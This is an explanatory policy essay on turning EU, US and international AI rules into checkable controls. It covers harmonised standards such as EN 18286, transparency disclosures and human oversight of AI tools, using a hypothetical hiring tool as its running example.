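Authorities assume that a provider following a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but the company behind the hiring tool would otherwise have to persuade an inspector that its own procedures satisfy Article 17. If the company can show that it follows EN 18286, an inspector who still finds a breach of Article 17 has to explain where the company departed from the standard or why the standard was not enough.

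Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality-management system, and the October 2025 draft follows that list closely. The table pairs some of these elements with draft clauses on the same subject.

| Article 17 requires | Draft clause | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including for changes to the system | 4.4 and 9.3 | A rule for when a retrained model needs a new assessment |
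| Testing and validation | 8.4 | Planned tests on applications the model has not seen |
| Data management | 8.5 | Records of where the training applications came from |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | Regular checks on which applicants the tool ranks low |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | A procedure for telling the authorities |
| Clear accountability | 5.3 | A named manager responsible for each duty |

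The legal effect depends on the standard's Annex ZA, which relates the standard's contents to the Act's requirements. The presumption extends only to requirements that the standard covers, so a provider has to read the annex before relying on the presumption. Article 11, for instance, requires a technical file on each high-risk system. The draft has a clause on product documentation, but a general standard cannot supply facts specific to one product, such as the hiring tool's error rates.

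The presumption fits Article 17 a little awkwardly, because the European Commission's revised request described it as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, whereas Article 17 places a duty on the provider. The Commission still treats Article 17 the same way, since it assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be a basis for presuming compliance with that article. A 2026 amendment to the Act also refers to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations".

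EN 18286 covers the provider's quality system, while the tool's accuracy comes under Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced the publication, therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything". According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard, which the consumer organisation ANEC helped to draft, also addresses human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. It covers these subjects through the provider's procedures, and JTC 21 is writing the detailed requirements on them separately.

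Harmonised standards can also remove the need for an outside check. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system whether or not it applies them. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess itself only if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise it must use an outside assessor. Products that contain AI can have a similar option. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that if product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment, adding a high-risk AI system does not remove that option. A weak standard could therefore do more damage than a weak guideline, because the standard may be the only thing an outsider has reviewed before the product goes on sale.

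### Late standards and postponed duties

Much of the technical detail is in standards that JTC 21 has been slower to finish. They cover risk management (prEN 18228), logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), datasets (prEN 18284) and conformity assessment (prEN 18285). The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The risk-management text was still a working draft in October 2025, when EN 18286 was ready for enquiry.

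CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026, prEN 18282), would finish its formal vote around December 2026 and reach the Official Journal around April 2027 if it moved at the same pace as the quality-management standard. Slovenia's standards body dated its copy of the quality-management draft January 2026, about five months before the formal vote closed and nine months before citation in the Official Journal. It dated its copy of the cybersecurity draft July 2026.

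CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. They had started work before the Act was final, and they could not simply reuse the best-known international standard. Reaching consensus among experts from many countries is also slow, especially on questions that nobody has standardised before.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry was positive.

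The shortcut gives outsiders less chance to change the text. Normally the drafters deal with comments from the enquiry before the formal vote. If there is no vote, JTC 21 deals with them in the next version. A trade union could point out a serious flaw in the hiring rules and still see the standard published with it. The small drafting group is a related problem, because the experts with time for intensive drafting are likely to be those whose employers pay them to do it.

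CEN and CENELEC responded to such concerns by saying that the wider working groups would still see each draft and could comment before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. They also said that the measure was temporary and that they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms. Despite the shortcut, EN 18286 still went through the last stage, a formal vote.

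Lawmakers meanwhile postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved the deadline from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. In the preamble, lawmakers attribute the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities, so faster drafting alone would not have solved the problem.

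The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties will begin on those dates even if some standards are still missing, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

Some systems will stay exempt from the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that type and model after the December deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to release products just before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards. How long a system stays exempt will depend heavily on whether retraining its model counts as a significant design change, and vendors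 will have an interest in deciding that it does not.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver standards that fall short, including on fundamental rights. These specifications also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to write any at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment. Its reluctance is understandable, since it would have to find the technical expertise that the committees now provide. But the power puts little pressure on CEN and CENELEC if they do not expect the Commission to use it.

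The amendments also loosen the common European baseline for particular industries. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit overlapping duties. AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Until that law has its own AI standards, machinery makers can use the ones written for the AI Act, so industries can still share standards even when their legal duties are in separate laws.

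### Who sits on the committees, and who decides questions of rights

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, although private organisations write it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for.

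In a count the group published in January 2025, 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness had launched that March. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be accurate, because membership may have changed and the categories differ. A freelance consultant who advises software companies could count as industry in the campaigners' figures and as an independent in the questionnaire.

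Better records could settle the matter, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics. JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

Membership numbers are a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an expert to attend every drafting call, while a charity may have one person following several committees. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this has to cover all their standards work. An EU-funded environmental coalition appears to monitor the AI drafts but take little part in the technical discussions. But the campaigners' description of a committee run by a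 few large companies is too simple. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and a small-business body convened the group that wrote EN 18286.

The Commission also defended industry's large role, arguing that writing technical standards requires people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to have engineers on the committee, but not to let them decide every question.

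Suppose the hiring tool recommends 10 per cent of applicants with domestic degrees for interview and 6 per cent of those with foreign degrees. An engineer can measure this gap reliably, but whether it is acceptable depends on what explains it and on how much unequal treatment society will tolerate for faster hiring. The committee writing a standard can make this decision about discrimination itself, by setting a maximum gap, or leave it to each provider, a company that wants to sell the tool. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 puts its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an informative annex, which gives non-binding guidance.

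*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that legislators, rather than standards bodies, should define ethical values and fundamental rights. It also asks for laws detailed enough to leave standards committees little discretion over what they mean. But legislators often use general words because they cannot agree on specific ones, or because a single number would not suit both hiring and medical diagnosis. More detailed laws would narrow the committees' choices but not remove them.

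The Commission's case rests on the controls before and after a standard is drafted. It writes the request and reviews the result, and Parliament or a member state can object after the standard is cited. These controls work best when a standard plainly contradicts the law. They are less useful when the law is vague and a committee has picked one of several defensible readings, because the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

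The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission argued that this does not extend to drafts, agendas and minutes, because these have no legal effect. It added that releasing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. But by the time a text has legal effect, it is too late for the public to influence that version. The public enquiry only partly solves this, because it comes after the committee has made its main choices.

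Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a strong argument against banning experts with conflicts, but a much weaker one against publishing a list of their affiliations, which would let outsiders see who was involved without excluding anyone.

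In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency were still open. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

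The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their work was meaningful. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. The finding does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, which remains hard to judge while the experts' affiliations are private.

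### American laws that reward a recognised framework

Some American states let companies use their adherence to standards as a legal defence. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that it had a written security programme that reasonably followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 series. The law does not require any company to adopt such a framework.

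The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. The defence also covers violations found in other ways, such as adversarial testing.

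Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, had a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It also required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme. The legislature delayed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the risk-management programme and concentrates on matters such as notices and human review. A company that adopted NIST's framework mainly to prepare for the original act has lost much of its legal reason for doing so, although the work may still help it in Texas.

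The Texas defence is easier to set up than the European presumption because the state did not have to commission a standard or wait for one, but it is also vaguer. The Commission checks a European standard against particular articles of the AI Act before citing it, whereas NIST wrote its profile as voluntary advice, with no threshold for compliance and without Texas law in mind. A judge would have to decide what substantial compliance with the profile means. Because the Texas act refers to the most recent version, NIST can also change what the defence requires by revising its guidance, without a vote in Texas.

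The incentives also differ. A European provider will have to meet the high-risk requirements whether or not it uses a standard, so the standard mainly makes compliance easier to prove. In Texas, a company that does not intend to discriminate may see little risk of being sued under the act, and so little benefit in a defence. The framework is most valuable there to companies that already expect scrutiny from the attorney general.

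## Turning transparency into checkable controls

To be checkable, a transparency control must specify who receives the information, what it must contain and when it is due. For the hiring tool, the content and timing differ for the rejected applicant, the employer and the public.

### Three audiences

An applicant needs to know that software ranked them, what information it used, what counted against them and how to get a person to review the result. A technical description of the model would not help. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers part of this by letting people ask a deployer to explain the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and the main elements of that decision. An inspector could test whether applicants get this information by submitting a dummy application and reading the response.

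To decide whether to buy the tool and how far to trust it, the employer needs to know which jobs and languages the vendor tested it on, how often it makes mistakes for different groups of applicants, where the training data came from and which uses the vendor advises against. After buying the tool, the employer also needs notice when the vendor changes the model. If the vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, it can pass on only what that company has told it.

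The public needs information about the system in general, such as how widely employers use it, what harm it has caused and which risks its developer looked for. Researchers and journalists do most of the reading on the public's behalf. Regulators can see more than any of these audiences because the law requires them to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Six attempts to write it down

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineers' association issued in 2021, grades the transparency of systems ranging from chatbots to robot vacuum cleaners. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Each level describes something that an assessor can look for. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 an interactive guide, and level 3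 a function that answers "why did you just do that?" The final version also has five levels for each audience, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

The test is easy to apply but also easy to pass. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so the hiring vendor could qualify with a good manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and want vendors to state the level for each audience. The draft also gives recruiters more information than it gives applicants. A recruiter is a user and, at level 3, could ask why the tool ranked someone low. The applicant probably belongs with the general public, where level 1 only requires the system to identify itself as a machine and higher levels add information about the data it collects.

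CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European edition of an international standard, sorts the information a company might disclose into four parts, covering the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the models inside it and the datasets. It sets no levels, and an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each item before deciding what to disclose, so a vendor can hardly fail to comply. The standard is more useful as a vocabulary. If an employer's contract asks for "data provenance" as the standard uses the term, two vendors should understand the request the same way. A vendor of hiring software can also describe its own system and refer to the model maker's documents for the model inside it.

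Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2018, are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. Developers have adapted the format freely, so two cards may have little in common. In *Advanced Technology Operationalisation Framework for Financial Institutions & Vendors*, Savinykh and Bucicoiu (2025) found that the usual cards do not map easily onto the records that banks must keep about their models, and wrote a sample card for banks' vendors. One row is for code and test data that the bank can use to confirm that the model behaves the same way on the bank's own machines. Another is for a link to the data behind the vendor's performance results, so that the bank can repeat the test. The card is the two practitioners' personal proposal, and no regulator requires it, but these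 rows are among the most checkable items in the six documents.

A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agrees to keep a file on each model, and to retain old versions until ten years after the model's release. The developer gives part of the file to companies that build products on the model, and must normally answer their further questions within 14 days. Regulators can request other parts. The code exempts most free, open-source models from these requirements, so a vendor that builds on one may have only a model card to rely on.

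A standard form sets out what the file must contain and how precise each answer must be for each reader. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the Commission's AI Office can learn a model's size to two significant figures, while national authorities and product makers get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion parameters. Product makers do not automatically receive the developer's account of how it dealt with bias in the training data. The hiring vendor would very much want that account, and could request it under the 14-day rule if it needed the information to comply with the AI Act.

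An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, including models and datasets, in a format that software can read. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. In SPDX 3.0, the entry for a model can link to an entry for each dataset used to train it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse images. A buyer with bills of materials from 200 vendors could have searched them all for LAION-5B in minutes, whereas a buyer with 200 model cards would have had to read each one, and some vendors might not have named their data.

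### Where the training data came from

The origin of training data matters to all three audiences, and the six documents treat it very differently.

| Document | What it asks for | What a checker could test |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 (draft) | The make-up and provenance of training data, at the higher levels for safety certifiers | Whether the record exists, if the vendor claims a high enough level |
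| ISO/IEC 12792 | A clause on data provenance, to use where appropriate | Whether a vendor that promised to follow the clause did so |
| Model card | As much detail as for the test data, or basic facts if the data is confidential | Whether the section contains anything specific |
| EU form | Tick boxes such as web crawling and user data, plus an account for authorities of how the developer obtained the data | Whether the answers match contracts and crawler records |
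| AI bill of materials | A named entry for each dataset | Whether the file exists and is the version listed |
| Bank card | Type of source, period, countries and exclusions, with a link to the retained data | Whether a sample of records fits the description |

Suppose the hiring vendor states that it trained the tool on 400,000 applications to German employers between 2019 and 2024. A checker can confirm within minutes that the statement exists. With access to the data, the checker can also count the records, look at the dates and ask for the contracts that gave the vendor the right to use the records. Establishing that the vendor used nothing else is much harder. If the vendor also copied CVs from a job site and didn't disclose them, everything in the statement could still pass inspection.

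A vendor's truthful answer may still suggest that a system is a poor fit for a particular buyer. In its 2011 guidance on models, which Savinykh and Bucicoiu quote, the Federal Reserve told banks to find out what data a vendor had used and how well it represented the bank's own situation. An employer in Portugal should likewise ask how well those German applications represent its own situation. A common standard can require the vendor to supply the facts the employer needs, but the employer still has to judge the fit.

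Outsiders can do some of the checking. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), the duty began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* calls for the main data collections, a narrative explanation of other sources, and the web domains from which the developer took the most content. A newspaper that finds its domain in a summary can check whether it had opted out of the developer's crawling. A missing domain proves little, because developers need not list smaller sources.

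### What the largest developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much 13 developers of general-purpose models disclosed. The index has 100 one-point indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

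The final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* draws a stronger conclusion than these scores support. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the team made several others stricter. A company could once earn a point for a description as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed. Mistral, which lost 37 points, submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

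Some of the retreat from transparency was real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not the one it put forward in 2025.

Training data was the weakest area. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the five indicators about the data's size, make-up and availability, and only IBM named the sources it had licensed. Companies were more willing to publish test results. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had been trained on the answers.

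The index records whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. The scores cover models from around May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since overtaken them.

Companies seem to answer specific questions. Wan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures. The two groups differ, so the proportions are not directly comparable, but some companies in the index described their measures for the first time because it had asked.

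### A legal floor in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some public disclosures from developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must meet additional requirements.

When a covered developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a report giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means, broadly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,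 in a single incident.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set risk thresholds, choose safeguards, secure unreleased model weights, respond to serious incidents and take account of national and international standards. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

Anyone with a web browser can check whether these documents exist, arrived on time and cover the required subjects. The act also requires each company to follow its framework, but checking this takes inside knowledge. Each developer sets its own thresholds, so two companies with very different safeguards can both comply.

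The act serves the public but does little for job applicants or employers. Most hiring vendors are far outside its scope, and a tool that unfairly rejects people with foreign degrees does not pose a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The act also does not require developers to disclose where their training data came from. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets.

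### Trade secrets and graded disclosure

Companies object that detailed disclosure would hand their work to competitors. A developer may have spent years assembling its training data, and a rival could save much of that effort by reading a good enough description. Copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from describing their data, according to Wan and colleagues, who note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

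The usual reply is to give different readers different amounts of detail, as the EU form does. California lets a company black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then ask for the full version later, and it is harder for the company to remove an embarrassing passage unnoticed.

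IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, including the training data, so full disclosure is at least possible. But IBM said the model cost about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more has more to protect. The companies thought to use the most computing power were also the least open about it. IBM's example is therefore better evidence that the leading developers could show this information to a regulator in confidence than that they could publish it without harming their business.

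A drawback of graded disclosure is that the people with the least information have to rely on those with more. Under the EU code, the developer keeps the regulators' part of the file until the AI Office asks for it, so the file protects no one unless the office asks. Each request must state its purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Business buyers can negotiate for more, and Savinykh and Bucicoiu recommend that banks settle their access to information while they are still choosing a vendor, when they have the most bargaining power.

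### Documents that nobody reads

A more damaging objection is that disclosure becomes paperwork. Vendors write vague answers, buyers file them, and nobody behaves differently. The thin answers on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets suggest this happens. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that documents should focus on the aspects of development that matter most in the real world, many of which concern data. Developers are also least willing to publish information about those aspects.

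Standard formats help with some of this. An employer that receives the same card from five vendors can see which one left the error rates blank, but would miss the gap in five brochures. Business customers seem to get more information. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing the resources behind their models as the other nine. Demand from buyers may explain the difference, but four companies are a small group, and some of them may have had less to hide.

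AI is also reducing the work of reading disclosures. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to find disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, for each company, the agent found information on 13 indicators that the human team had missed, and missed information on eight that the humans had found. It also returned irrelevant material that an expert had to remove. The agent ran on Claude 4, a 2025 model, and current models should do better. A buyer with hundreds of suppliers could have software compare all their documents and send a person only the gaps and contradictions.

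Comparing vendors' answers cannot reveal a false answer that looks complete. To catch one, somebody has to test a few claims against the product, for example by rerunning the vendor's accuracy test on data the vendor has not seen. A common format makes these spot checks easier because the checker knows where to find each claim and what it is supposed to mean.

None of this helps rejected applicants much, since they cannot compare vendors and take their application to a better one. The useful control for them is requiring employers to send a clear notice and a reason with each decision. An inspector can check this by reading a sample of the letters.

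## Turning human oversight into checkable controls

When an AI tool is used to assess an application, the rejection letter may offer the applicant a review by a person. An inspector can check whether the letter includes this offer, but the review helps only if the reviewer notices the tool's mistakes. Laws and standards on human oversight mostly cover the arrangements around the reviewer, which are much easier to check than the reviewer's performance.

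### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, is mainly a rule about design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

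The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The first two are to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The other three are to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

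The article sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but not for hiring tools or other uses. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The German engineering association VDE lists another duty, to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. The recruiter overseeing a hiring tool therefore usually works for the employer, but the vendor has the duty to make that recruiter aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus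 on providers deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. Deadlines set by the employer, for example, can tempt recruiters to ignore a vendor's on-screen warning.

There is little international guidance on human oversight. ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) is written for boards of directors, who should ensure that oversight arrangements suit the risks of the AI their organisation uses, according to extracts from Unified Compliance. ISO/IEC's draft 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers the subject directly and applies to all types of organisation. Germany's standards body took comments on it until 16 February 2026. The draft contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company could not fail an audit against it.

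The European committee JTC 21 first put human oversight in the same draft standard as logging and transparency, but has since given it a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The contents list in the German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias. German comments closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, so the text is some way from giving anyone a presumption of conformity. The scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as a standard for all sectors, intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The draft also covers measures that deployers carry out, so it could affect an employer through the vendor's instructions.

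### Controls on paper

An auditor can check most of these demands without watching anyone work.

| Control | What an auditor can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Named overseer | A name and a job description | Whether that person has time to look |
| Training | Attendance and test scores | Whether they recognise a bad ranking on a busy afternoon |
| Authority | A written power to override the tool | Whether a manager complains when they use it |
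| Stop function | That the button works | Whether anyone would know when to press it |
| Awareness of automation bias | A warning on the screen and a signed slide | Whether people rely on the tool any less |

The controls are still worth having. A recruiter without the power to override a ranking can't correct it, however alert they are, and an auditor can press the stop button to find out whether it works. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies a difficult trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments on real overseers, which take more resources and depend on the setting.

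### One reviewer for 4,000 applications

Suppose a large employer receives 4,000 applications a day and a careful review of the tool's ranking takes two minutes per application. Reviewing them all would take about 133 hours a day, so the employer would need 17 full-time reviewers working eight-hour days without breaks.

The company could also appoint a recruiter as the overseer, send her on a course, give her written authority to overrule any ranking and show her the stop button. Every control in the table would then be in place, but if she tried to look at all 4,000 applications, she would have about seven seconds for each. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the risk, so an inspector could argue that one reviewer is not enough. However, the article has no figure for minutes per case or cases per person. In a comment to the *Financial Times* that the Ford School (2025)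 reproduces, Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, notes that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

A more demanding control would cap the number of cases each reviewer handles per hour. With a cap of 30, the employer would have to hire the 17 people or send fewer applications through the tool. Auditors can easily check the cap from logs, but the logs record time rather than attention, and a reviewer can leave a file open while answering email.

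One reviewer could still usefully spend two minutes on each of 240 randomly chosen applications, including ones the tool ranked low. If the tool misjudges 5 per cent of applicants, the sample should contain about 12 mistakes, enough for the employer to see that something is wrong. The sample would not help the 188 or so misjudged applicants outside it. An employer that relies on sampling is overseeing the tool, not each decision, and should not tell applicants that a person reviewed their own case.

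### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, which an agency can satisfy by having an official rubber-stamp the output. Others require that officials be able to override the algorithm, which helps only if they do so in the right cases. Green concluded from earlier research that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies could make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Green proposes that agencies be required to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Policymakers have made little progress toward such a requirement. Spatola (2026),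 in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a recruiter does when deciding whom to interview. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems.

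Whether human involvement helped depended largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people scored 55 per cent and the combination reached 69 per cent, four more mistakes per hundred reviews than the AI made alone. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the software. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. Adding an explanation to the recruiter's screen is therefore not evidence that a vendor has improved oversight.

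Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and most experiments measured overall accuracy. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI now outperforms people at more tasks, so if the pattern holds, a reviewer who second-guesses every output would make the results worse in more jobs.

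In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. One group worked alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

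Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. Participants often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But they were not especially likely to ignore discriminatory advice.

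The experiment gave participants some reason to accept discrimination. Human-resources staff earned more if the applicant they picked had done well at adding up numbers. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Real recruiters may face similar pressure. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

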